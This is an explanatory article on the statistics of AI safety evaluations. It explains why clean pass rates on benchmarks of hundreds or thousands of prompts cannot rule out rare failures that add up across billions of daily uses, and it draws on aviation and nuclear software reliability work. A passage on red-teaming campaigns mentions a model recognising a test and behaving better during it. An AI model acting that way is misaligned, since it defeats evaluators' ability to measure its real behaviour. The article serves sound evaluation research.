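# Whether safety test scores can reveal harms that grow with the number of users

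## What a safety score counts and what a deployment adds up

A safety evaluation tests how often an AI system does something unsafe. AI developers or outside researchers give the system a fixed number of prompts or tasks, judge what it does, and report the pass rate, which is the percentage of trials without an unsafe result. Most of the systems tested are language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to reply to written prompts, or products built on these models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT.

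A product of this kind may answer billions of messages a day. Its total harm depends on how often it fails, how bad each failure is, and whether failures happen one at a time or affect many people at once. A pass rate directly measures only how often the system fails, and only on the test inputs. People nevertheless act on these scores, so it matters which conclusions about total harm a pass rate can support. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) found static benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) in companies' deployment criteria and marketing, in procurement guidelines and in public policy debate.

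### How an evaluation produces a pass rate

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) ran a standard safety test before applying their own method. They gave each of five small, freely downloadable models the same 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark of requests that a safe model should refuse. One asks how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their banking details.

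A language model writes a reply by computing a probability for every possible next word, picking one, and repeating until the reply is complete. If the pick is random, the same prompt can lead to a refusal on one occasion and to instructions on another. For their baseline score, Angell and colleagues removed the randomness by always taking the most probable word, and so got one reply per request. A judge, which was a language model with extra training for this job, then graded each reply 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The researchers counted 0.75 and above as harmful.

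By that rule, Llama-3.2-1B, the weakest of the five, failed on 16.6 percent of the requests, Phi-4 on 1.0 percent, and Olmo-3-7B on 0.3 percent, or one request out of 313. Their pass rates were 83.4, 99.0 and 99.7 percent.

Some other evaluations use human judges, and some give the system a task on a computer and grade its actions instead of its words. In all of them, someone had to choose the scoring rule. If Angell and colleagues had set the threshold at 0.5, no pass rate could have gone up and some might have gone down, with no change in the models.

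A failure is an output or action that the scoring rule marks as unsafe, and the failure rate is the probability that one use of the system produces a failure. Harm is the damage that results in the world. Researchers often blur this distinction by calling the output itself "harmful". A reply with working instructions for a scam is a failure whether the person who asked is a fraudster, a bank's security trainer or someone who never uses the instructions.

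Weidinger and colleagues illustrate the difference with misinformation. Evaluators can check whether a statement is accurate from the model's output, but they have to study people using the system to learn whether they believe it, and the wider setting in which people pass it on to learn how it spreads. An ordinary safety score measures only the output. Output that passes a test can also cause harm. Weidinger and colleagues imagine generated code that works but that users often misunderstand and misapply.

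### Two senses in which the score is bounded

With 313 requests and one reply to each, the smallest failure rate above zero that a test can measure is 1 in 313, or about 0.3 percent, which is the rate measured for Olmo-3-7B. Models with true failure rates of one in a million and one in a billion would both most likely score 100 percent on the same test. Increasing the number of trials to ten thousand lowers the smallest measurable rate to 0.01 percent.

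The score is also bounded because one trial can count for at most one failure. Suppose two models each fail on one of the 313 requests, the first by drafting the banking email and the second by giving a usable route to a nerve agent. Both have a pass rate of 99.7 percent. The judge's finer grades change little here, since they stop at 1 whatever the request was about. More trials, no matter how many, would make the estimated failure rate more precise but would not measure how much harm a failure does, because scoring each reply as a yes or a no discards that information.

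Total harm increases with each additional failure, and a single failure can add a little harm or a great deal.

### Total harm as a sum

Let N be the number of times people use a system over some period. N reflects the system's reach, meaning how many people it serves and how often they use it. For each use i, let X_i be 1 if the use produces a failure and 0 if it does not, and let S_i be the severity, the amount of harm that this failure causes. Total harm is then

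H = X₁S₁ + X₂S₂ + … + X_N S_N.

This assumes that severity can be measured in a common unit, such as money lost or injuries, which is a large assumption when the failures range from bad tax advice to help with a weapon. It also leaves out any harm from outputs that the scoring rule passed.

The expected value of the sum is

E[H] = N × p × s,

where p is the failure rate and s the average severity of a failure. The product holds more widely than one might think. The mean of a sum equals the sum of the means even when the terms depend on one another, so the formula does not require that failures happen independently. It does require the right averages. The rate p has to be the average over the uses that really occur, and s has to be the average over failures, with no extra weight for the kinds of use that are common but seldom go wrong.

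Some invented numbers show how much the choice of average matters. In a billion uses, 999 of every 1,000 are routine requests, with a failure rate of one in a million and 1 unit of harm per failure. The rest are questions about medication, with a failure rate of one in ten thousand and 100 units of harm per failure. The routine requests produce 999 failures and 999 units of harm, while the million medication questions produce 100 failures and 10,000 units. An analyst who averaged severity over all uses would get about 1.1 units per failure and a total near 1,200, when the expected total is about 11,000.

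Severity can also change with reach. A false rumour that a chatbot repeats to ten people may do nothing, but the same rumour told to ten million might start a run on a bank. In such a case the formula is still correct at any given N, but the value of s from a small trial doesn't apply to a large launch. The formula also gives only a mean, which doesn't show whether failures are clustered. The expected number of failures is the same for a system that fails one user in a million every day as for one that fails all its users at once on one day in a million.

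### One in a million, tested and deployed

A system with a failure rate of one in a million (p = 10⁻⁶) has an expected 0.01 failures in a test of 10,000 independent trials, which is a large test by current standards. The chance of no failures in the test is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000, or about 99 percent. If the developer then releases the system unchanged and people use it a billion times a day, the expected number of failures is 10⁹ × 10⁻⁶ = 1,000 a day, or 365,000 a year.

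For some dangers the number of failures matters less than whether there is one at all. If each use fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in N uses is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 10⁻⁶ and a million uses, the chance of at least one failure is about 63 percent. Angell and colleagues work the same example in a footnote and approximate this chance as N × p, which is 1. But N × p is the expected number of failures, and it approximates the chance of at least one only when it is far below 1. On some days there will be two or three failures, and on more than a third of days there will be none. With a billion uses, the chance of at least one failure is practically 1.

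Real prompts vary in risk, so *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives each query its own probability of failure, p_i. The chance of at least one failure is then 1 − ∏(1 − p_i), where ∏ means multiplying the terms for all N queries. This formula is meant for high-stakes cases in which a single failure could be a catastrophe. It is of little use for frequent, smaller failures, because it cannot exceed 1 and is practically the same for 50 expected failures as for 50,000.

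### How much people use a large assistant

A billion uses a day is a modest figure for the largest assistants. The best first-hand count is in *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which draws on OpenAI's records. In June 2025, people on ChatGPT's consumer plans sent 2.627 billion messages a day, up from 451 million a year earlier. The count excludes business, enterprise and education accounts. By July 2025, 700 million weekly users were sending 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each.

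The number of users has grown much larger since. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) gives more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026. If each of them still sent 26 messages a week, the total would be around 4.4 billion a day. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start, which would raise this estimate, though an influx of new and lighter users would lower it. Other assistants operate on a similar scale. *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, a report by the Polish broadcaster TVN24, puts Google's Gemini app at a billion monthly users and Meta AI at more than a billion, but these figures are not comparable with ChatGPT's weekly ones.

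At 4.4 billion messages a day, a failure rate of one in a million per message produces about 4,400 failures a day. The same rate is close to negligible for the average user, who sends 26 messages a week. If failures are spread evenly, about one user in 750 would encounter one in a year.

The number of users can also grow after testing ends. Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, told the interviewer Kantrowitz in *OpenAI* that weekly users had risen from 1 billion to 1.2 billion in two months. If the model and people's habits stay the same, that growth raises the expected number of failures by a fifth without changing the published pass rate.

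It is also becoming less clear what counts as one use. Mediasat describes OpenAI's "dots", personal agents that run all the time, act without a prompt, and can sign in to websites with the user's permission. A count of messages misses much of what such an agent does. N and p must use the same unit, because multiplying a failure rate per task by a number of messages gives a meaningless figure.

Safety scores and user numbers rarely appear together, but OpenAI's figures on mental health come close. In October 2025, the company announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that it had updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports the company's rough estimate that 0.15 percent of weekly users showed signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm. With 800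 million users at the time, that is 1.2 million people a week. This figure counts the users who showed these signs and doesn't measure how often ChatGPT failed them.

heise's German article *ChatGPT* reports that about 0.01 percent of messages show signs of psychosis or mania, and that OpenAI considered 27 percent of responses desirable before the update and 92 percent after it. At 2.6 billion messages a day, 0.01 percent is about 260,000. If the scored conversations resemble everyday ones, the number of responses that fall short would have dropped from about 190,000 a day to about 21,000, which is a large improvement but still leaves a large number. These figures don't include an estimate of how a poor response affects the person who reads it.

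### The inferences between a score and a total

An evaluator has to make several inferences to get from a pass rate to a claim about total harm, and any one of them can be wrong even if the others are sound.

- From a clean result to a low failure rate. Zero failures in a test is the likely outcome for a perfectly safe system and also for one that fails once in a million uses. Statisticians state the highest rate still compatible with the result, at a chosen level of confidence, as an upper confidence bound.
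- From few queries to many. Jones and colleagues put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, against billions a day in deployment. Risk often sits in a small number of unusually effective prompts, and a small sample may contain none of them.
- From test inputs to real inputs. Test authors write or select their prompts, and the public sends whatever it likes. Jones and colleagues use separate symbols for the two distributions and then assume, for the purpose of forecasting, that they are the same.
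- From counts to severity. A pass rate gives every failure equal weight. If severity is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values are common enough to dominate the total, then most of the harm may come from a handful of failures that no test happened to include.
- From separate failures to shared ones. Trials in a test are usually scored one by one. In deployment a single faulty update can reach every user on the same afternoon.

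## What a clean test result says about a rare failure rate

A test with no failures is good evidence against a high failure rate and weak evidence against a low one. To find out how high a rate the result leaves open, suppose that each of n trials fails independently with the same probability p. The chance of a clean result is then (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The 95 percent upper confidence bound is the value of p at which this chance has shrunk to 5 percent:

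(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the bound on p is about 3/n.

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, a test with no failures in n trials gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought the rule to doctors' attention in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminded surgeons of it when some were claiming no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of operations. The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the zero-failure case of the Clopper-Pearson interval. This interval is calculated directly from the binomial distribution, so it also gives bounds for tests that did produce failures. The usual textbook margin of error is useless for a clean test because it depends on how much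 the results vary, and here they are all the same.

A 95 percent confidence bound means that if the true failure rate is above the bound, a clean result had less than a 5 percent chance of happening. The probability that the rate is below the bound also depends on how plausible each rate was before the test, so it need not be 95 percent.

AdvBench, a widely used public benchmark, has 520 harmful requests. If a model passes all of them, an evaluator can say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.57 percent. At a billion uses a day, that would be consistent with up to 5.7 million failures a day. To show with the same confidence that the expected number is at most one a day, an evaluator would need about 3 billion trials without a failure.

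Even then, the bound would apply only to the expected number of failures. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, criticise people who took 3 as a reasonable upper limit on the number of events in a second experiment of the same size. The actual count varies by chance around its mean, and confidence in that limit is only between 87.5 and 93.75 percent. This variation hardly matters when millions of failures are expected each day, but it does matter when only one is expected.

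### The bound is not an estimate

The figure of 5.7 million is an upper bound, and the likely number may be far lower. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson object that the rule of three gives a worst case when decision makers also want a likely value. They propose 2/(5n), which approximates the estimate that minimizes the largest expected error. For 520 clean trials this is 0.077 percent, or about 770,000 failures a day at a billion uses a day.

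Analysts can also combine a test result with what they knew before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) considers a new contrast agent for X-rays that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives a bound of 1.8 percent. But the old agent caused reactions in only 0.15 percent of patients, and an analyst who starts from that figure gets a mean estimate of 0.022 percent and a 95 percent limit of 0.11 percent. An analyst who assumes no prior knowledge still has to choose how to express that mathematically, and the standard choices gave limits from almost zero to 1.8 percent.

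An AI developer could start its estimate from the previous model's failure rate in use, if it had measured that rate. A new capability has no such record, so the estimate would mostly reflect the analyst's assumptions.

Winkler and colleagues also show that a high bound on an error rate can make a risk look smaller. A screening test for newborns had given about 13,000 correct negatives when the daughter of one of the researchers became the first to test positive. Her estimated chance of having the disorder was 1.8 percent using the rule-of-three bound as the false-alarm rate, and 5.3 percent using their best estimate of that rate. A higher failure rate always means more total harm, so a high bound errs on the safe side when estimating total harm. But an evaluator who used a high bound on a judge's false-alarm rate to dismiss a reply the judge had flagged would not be erring on the safe side.

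### Kaur's two hypotheses

Kaur (2026) asks how much a clean result from red-teaming, which means trying to provoke failures, should change someone's mind. The paper, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, is a July 2026 preprint from APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company.

Kaur compares an unsafe system, with failure rate p_u, and an acceptable one, with the lower rate r × p_u. In most of the examples r is 0.5, because a fifty percent reduction is what safety reports most often claim. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the chance of getting it from the unsafe system divided by the chance of getting it from the acceptable one:

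Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − r × p_u)]^n.

After a clean result, the odds that the system is unsafe are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio Λ₀. With 520 prompts, an unsafe rate of 0.1 percent and an acceptable rate of 0.05 percent, Λ₀ is 0.77. Someone who started at even odds would still think the system 44 percent likely to be unsafe.

If the evaluator wants Λ₀ to be no higher than some threshold τ, the number of clean trials has to be at least

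n = ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u)/(1 − r × p_u)] ≈ −ln τ / [p_u × (1 − r)].

Kaur derives τ from how bad each kind of error is. If releasing an unsafe system is L times as bad as a needless delay, and the prior odds are O₀, then τ = 1/(L × O₀). A regulator who starts at even odds and considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as a needless delay needs τ = 0.01. Reaching that threshold takes 915 clean trials when the unsafe rate is 1 percent, and 92,097 when it is 0.01 percent.

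Both of Kaur's theorems follow from this formula once there is a limit, N_max, on how many trials an evaluator can run. The limit implies a lowest testable rate:

p_min ≈ −ln τ / [N_max × (1 − r)].

According to the two theorems, some feasible number of clean trials will shift the odds by the required factor if the unsafe rate is above p_min, but no feasible number will if the rate is below it, however varied the prompts are. With 100,000 trials and a requirement only that the odds halve, p_min is about 1.4 in 100,000. At that rate, a system used a billion times a day would fail about 14,000 times a day.

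The proofs are a few lines long, and Kaur does not claim they are mathematically new. The strength of the second theorem also depends on the choice of N_max, and 100,000 is an assumption about budgets. If running and grading a short prompt cost one cent, 100,000 trials would cost $1,000 and 3 billion would cost $30 million, which the largest developers could afford.

Finding enough prompts and judging the replies accurately are probably bigger obstacles than money. Nobody has 3 billion separate, realistic prompts. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000 would also raise 300,000 false alarms, which people would have to check before calling the result clean. If the judge missed half of the real failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would double.

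Current tests are far smaller. To see whether Claude Sonnet 5.5 misleads users, the AI developer Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions and had another AI model review them. A clean result in a test of that size would put an upper bound of about 0.07 percent on the failure rate. Engineers of safety-critical systems faced the same limit on testing long before AI developers did.

### Which failures an ordinary test can rule out

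Kaur uses the term "false certification" for a clean result from a system whose true failure rate is p. The probability of a false certification on a test of n items is (1 − p)^n. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items.

| True failure rate | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
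| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A system that fails once in 1,000 uses would pass a 520-prompt test with no failures more often than not. It would pass all 313 requests in StrongREJECT 73.1 percent of the time.

Kaur then presents a "claims ladder" listing how many clean trials each kind of claim requires. The lowest rung is an upper confidence bound, which any number of clean trials will give. For the other rungs, the number of trials depends on the unsafe rate the evaluator wants to rule out, with the acceptable rate set at half of it.

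| Claim | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds shift towards safety by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| False certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds shift by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds shift by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Kaur wrote the paper partly to argue against the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless, and the first column supports Kaur's position. Seven of the eight suites have at least the 299 items needed for a 95 percent chance of catching a one-in-100 failure rate. A developer who runs 520 prompts and sees no failures has good reason to think that the system fails on less than 1 percent of such prompts, so even a small test is useful for ruling out common failures.

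But a tenfold shift in the odds is from a failure rate of 1 percent towards one of 0.5 percent. At a billion uses a day, those rates would produce 10 million and 5 million failures a day.

### One failure against a clean result

Kaur also calculates when a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean result. The two are equally strong when the unsafe rate is about ln(1/r)/[2n(1 − r)], which is 0.133 percent for 520 prompts and r = 0.5. Below this threshold, the single failure is stronger evidence. At 0.1 percent, for example, one failure multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by 1.54, while a clean result multiplies them by 0.77. At still lower rates, the multiplier for one failure approaches 2 and the multiplier for a clean result approaches 1, so a clean result provides almost no evidence. The threshold is inversely proportional to the number of trials, and falls to about 7 in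 a million for 100,000 trials.

Above the crossing point, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. When the unsafe rate is 1 percent, a clean result on 520 prompts divides the odds that the system is unsafe by about 14, and a single failure divides them by about 7. A single failure lowers the odds because an unsafe system would average about five failures and an acceptable one between two and three. Kaur points out that a single failure raises the odds only when the unsafe rate is below twice the crossing point, or about 0.27 percent here.

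The comparison also depends heavily on r, because a single failure can multiply the odds by at most 1/r. That limit is 2 only because Kaur defines an acceptable system as one that fails half as often as an unsafe one. If the acceptable rate were a thousandth of the unsafe rate, one failure could multiply the odds by almost 1,000. For dangers where the acceptable rate is close to zero, a single failure would be far more alarming than Kaur's figures suggest. A reproducible failure also proves that the system can fail that way, which no number of clean trials can rule out.

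The choice of r matters much less for clean results. Lowering the acceptable rate almost to zero only halves the required number of trials, from 458 for a tenfold shift to 230, at an unsafe rate of 1 percent. A higher r requires more trials, since detecting a 10 percent improvement takes about five times as many as detecting a 50 percent one. No choice of r makes a one-in-a-billion failure rate detectable with 100,000 ordinary trials.

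Changing the scoring rule is more promising. Kaur's theorems apply to the failure rate under any fixed rule, and a stricter judge that also flags borderline replies will find more failures, which can lift a category's rate above p_min. But the evaluator has then certified a low rate of borderline replies, and needs a further argument about how often borderline replies accompany dangerous ones. The second theorem also does not rule out methods such as importance sampling, which makes failures artificially common and then corrects the estimate. All of these results concern the test's own inputs, which Kaur found to differ measurably from ordinary users' queries.

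### Prompts that resemble one another

The calculations so far assume independent trials, but benchmark authors often write many prompts from a few templates. A model that refuses one prompt from a template will probably refuse the others too, so the extra prompts add less information than the same number of independent ones would.

Survey statisticians adjust for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of items in a group and ρ is the correlation within groups. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 520 prompts are equivalent to about 274 independent ones. With groups of 25 and the same correlation, the design effect is 3.4, and the 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes the extreme case, where results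 within a group always agree and each group counts as one observation. If the 520 prompts came from 21 such groups, a clean result would only bound the failure rate at 13 percent.

Kaur advises against putting the effective sample size into the rule of three, which would give a bound of about 2 percent for 153 prompts. The design effect is an approximation for variances, and the Clopper-Pearson interval needs a whole number of independent trials. A beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate differ from group to group, is a better choice. For the same groups of 25, it gives a bound of about 1.2 percent, about twice the original 0.57 percent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a position paper, also supports modelling the clusters. It compared several kinds of interval on simulated clustered data, and only those from a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters contained the true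 value as often as they should at every sample size.

A clean result makes the problem worse, because the evaluator can't estimate ρ when every trial has the same outcome. Miller's formula for a clustered standard error gives zero for the same reason. The evaluator would have to estimate ρ from other data, such as the results of an older model that failed on some of the same prompts, or assume a high value to be safe.

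### Prompts and replies as different units

The most obvious groups are several replies sampled from the same prompt. Pseudoreplication is the statistical term for treating repeated measurements of one thing as independent. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies the term to repeated answers to one question. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test scores, avoids the error by resampling whole questions instead of individual replies.

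Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, a language model now several generations old. On four of 328 held-out prompts, the model gave a response that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2 percent of prompts, with an exact 95 percent interval from 0.33 to 3.09 percent. But Anthropic had sampled five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of replies that failed. If one bad reply was enough to count a prompt, between 4 and 20 replies failed, or 0.24 to 1.2 percent. Total harm depends on the rate per reply, because users receive replies, and nobody can work out that rate from the card.

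For agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, the natural unit to count is a whole run. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on agent safety, points out that each step depends on earlier ones. Counting every step as a separate trial would therefore make a test look much larger than it is. The paper adds that safety layers built on the same model can fail together.

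Kaur proposes a reporting template that would clear up most of these ambiguities. For each category of harm, developers would state the trial unit, the exact numbers of trials and failures, the number of replies per prompt, the correlation within groups, and upper bounds with and without an adjustment for clustering. They would also state the strongest claim that the test supports and whether they suspect that the true rate is below p_min. If they do, they would declare that clean results cannot certify the category and name the other evidence they are relying on. Developers already have most of this information after a test. In a preliminary review of nine documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result with exact numbers of both failures and trials, and none with the correlation needed to interpret such numbers.

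### Comparing two models takes more trials

Developers often want to show that a new model is safer than the old one, which is harder than bounding one model's failure rate. It depends on statistical power, the chance that a test will detect a real difference. In Kaur's simulations, AdvBench had only a 22.6 percent chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. For an 80 percent chance, a developer would need about 3,679 prompts for each model. Yet a model that fails 1 percent of the time has less than a 5 percent chance of passing 299 prompts without a failure, so a test can be large enough to certify a model but too small to compare it with another. In Angell and colleagues' baseline test, Phi-4 failed three times and Olmo-3-7B failed once, a difference that could easily be chance.

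### Tests that separate safe models from unsafe ones

A skilled tester can provoke failures more often than they occur in ordinary use. Suppose a red-teaming procedure produces a failure with probability q₁ in an unsafe model and q₀ in an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio of a clean result over n independent runs is then [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]^n.

In Kaur's illustration, a procedure finds a failure with probability q₁ = 0.9 if the model is unsafe and q₀ = 0.1 if it is safe. A single run that finds nothing divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If the unsafe rate is one in 1,000, an evaluator would need about 4,400 ordinary prompts to shift the odds as far.

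The attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a failure, doesn't measure how much an evaluator can learn from a clean result. If a procedure succeeds 90 percent of the time against both unsafe and acceptable models, finding nothing in a new model gives no evidence about which kind it is. If the success rate against acceptable models, q₀, is instead 85 percent, five clean runs divide the odds that the model is unsafe by about 7.6, which is less than a single clean run of the better procedure achieves.

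Developers can measure q₁ by trying the procedure on a reference model known to be unsafe. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result. Measuring q₀ is harder because it requires a model already known to be acceptable. If the model being tested recognises the test and behaves better during it, the real q₁ would also be lower than the one measured on the reference model. A run has to mean the whole campaign, so an expert who tries a hundred prompts, choosing each in light of the last reply, has completed one run.

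A campaign can show whether a determined expert can make the model fail, but it doesn't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use, which partly determines total harm. To estimate that rate from the campaign's result, the developer needs to know how the failure rate in use differs between models that resist the campaign and models that don't.

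## What safety-critical engineering concluded about testing for very rare failures

In civil aviation, the best-known requirement for critical equipment is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. The requirement is this strict because airlines fly many aircraft for many years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft also carries many critical systems, which adds to the risk. By the early 1990s software ran much of this equipment, and engineers had to ask whether any test could show that the software met the requirement.

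### Testing without looking inside

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long such a test would take. They began with black-box testing, in which testers feed inputs to a program and check its outputs without examining how it works.

Suppose a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so a single copy on test would run for an average of 1.14 million years before it failed. With ten copies running at once, the first failure would take about 114,000 years on average, and with 10,000 copies it would take 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought tests would rarely use more than ten copies because fault-tolerant systems were so expensive. Showing with 95 percent confidence that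 the failure rate is no higher than one per 10¹⁰ hours would take even longer, about 3 × 10¹⁰ hours of testing without a failure by the rule of three.

The test time also depends on how often the system handles an input. Butler and Finelli assumed that a flight-control program handles ten inputs a second and that testing each one takes a tenth of a second. At the same testing speed, a program that handles one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing. They considered this little help for aircraft, whose designers cannot slow the controls down to make them easier to test.

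### Growth models, redundancy and good practice

Engineers had hoped to avoid these test times with reliability growth models. Testers fix each bug as it appears, record how the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this on published data from six programs. In one, the probability of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the equivalent time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

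Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. In their example, a command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose 3.6-fold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution. A fix can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one.

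Redundancy works well for hardware that wears out. The software equivalent is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, run them all, and use the majority output. If three versions each fail independently once in a million executions, two of them will fail together only about three times in 10¹² executions. But in Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 versions and a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. According to Littlewood and Strigini, one reason is that some inputs are difficult for everyone, so programmers who work separately still make mistakes in handling the same inputs.

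Testers can't easily show that a particular set of versions is an exception. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would put the system's failure rate at about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, when the true rate was about 10⁻⁷.

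A good development process is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If all ten systems produced by a method have been highly reliable, and nothing else is known about the method, the estimated chance that it will succeed again is 11/12. Mathematical proofs can show that a program matches its specification, but the specification may misdescribe the real world. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining all these kinds of evidence would support somewhat stronger claims, but not claims near 10⁻⁹.

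Aviation authorities responded by prescribing good practice for software instead of stating a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini considered this an insufficient substitute. Under British nuclear industry guidelines, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software had a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand, where a demand is an occasion on which a safety system has to act. Plant designers had to get the rest of the required safety from separate mechanisms.

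Even a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand proved hard to justify. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, describes the licensing of the Sizewell B reactor in the early 1990s. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported 10⁻⁴ for the software in the reactor's primary protection system. A review of the whole plant then found that 10⁻³ would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. Testing can support 10⁻³ with 99 percent confidence if the software handles 4,602 demands without failure. Engineers ran extensive tests that supported the 10⁻³ claim, but only after the reactor had its licence.

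In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) concluded that their basic message was still valid after twenty years. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but in a very long test, sample size matters less than whether the test equipment works and whether the oracle, the means of judging each output, is correct. They also denied having set a fixed limit such as 10⁻⁴, which other writers had attributed to them. How strong a claim anyone can support depends on the system and the available evidence.

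### How far a clean record reaches

Littlewood and Strigini preferred Bayesian calculations to confidence bounds because they give a probability for the event that people care about, the next failure. For separate trials the calculation is short. Before the test, let every failure rate p between 0 and 1 be equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. The chance of n clean trials at a given p is (1 − p)^n, and its average over all values of p is

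∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1).

The average chance of n + m clean trials is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing this by the first result gives the chance that the next m trials are clean if the first n were:

P(next m clean | n clean) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

After n clean trials, the chance that the next m uses are all clean is about one half when m = n, however long the test was. When m = 1,000n, it is about 0.1 percent. After 10,000 clean trials, the chance that the next billion uses are all clean is about 1 in 100,000, and the expected number of failures among them is about 100,000.

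In Littlewood and Strigini's version of this result for continuous operation, a system that has run without failure for some period has a 50:50 chance of running for as long again. A more optimistic prior helps only if it is already close to the conclusion. In one of their examples, an observer sees 1,000 hours of operation without failure and wants to conclude that the system has an even chance of lasting a million hours. To reach that conclusion, the observer must have put the chance at about 46 percent or more before seeing any of those hours.

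### If the fault may be absent altogether

A uniform prior gives no weight to the possibility that p is exactly zero. But a simple program might be free of the fault in question, in which case it will never fail in that way however many people use it. Let θ be the prior probability that p = 0, and spread the rest of the belief evenly as before. The chance that the next m trials are clean is then

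[θ + (1 − θ)/(n + m + 1)] / [θ + (1 − θ)/(n + 1)].

The middle column of the table gives this chance after 10,000 clean trials when the next 10 million have to be clean.

| Prior belief that p = 0 | Other beliefs spread evenly | Other beliefs in the worst place |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50.1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 99.9% | 10.1% |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 50.2% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 90.1% |

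A prior belief of 10 percent raises the answer from 0.1 to 99.9 percent, which seems far too high for a test of 10,000 trials. The jump occurs because the uniform prior implies that an imperfect system almost certainly fails more than once in 10,000 uses, so a test with no failures rules out nearly every possibility except perfection. If imperfect systems usually fail once in a million uses, the test rules out very little, because they nearly always pass it.

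The last column is calculated by placing all the belief not assigned to perfection on the failure rate that gives the worst result. That rate is low enough for the system to pass the test and high enough for it to fail during the longer period of use. Passing the test therefore raises the result only slightly above the prior belief in perfection. It raises the result more when the period of use is short. If the period of use is as long as the test (m = n), a 50 percent prior belief in perfection guarantees at least an 83 percent chance of no failures.

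### Conservative Bayesian inference and its critics

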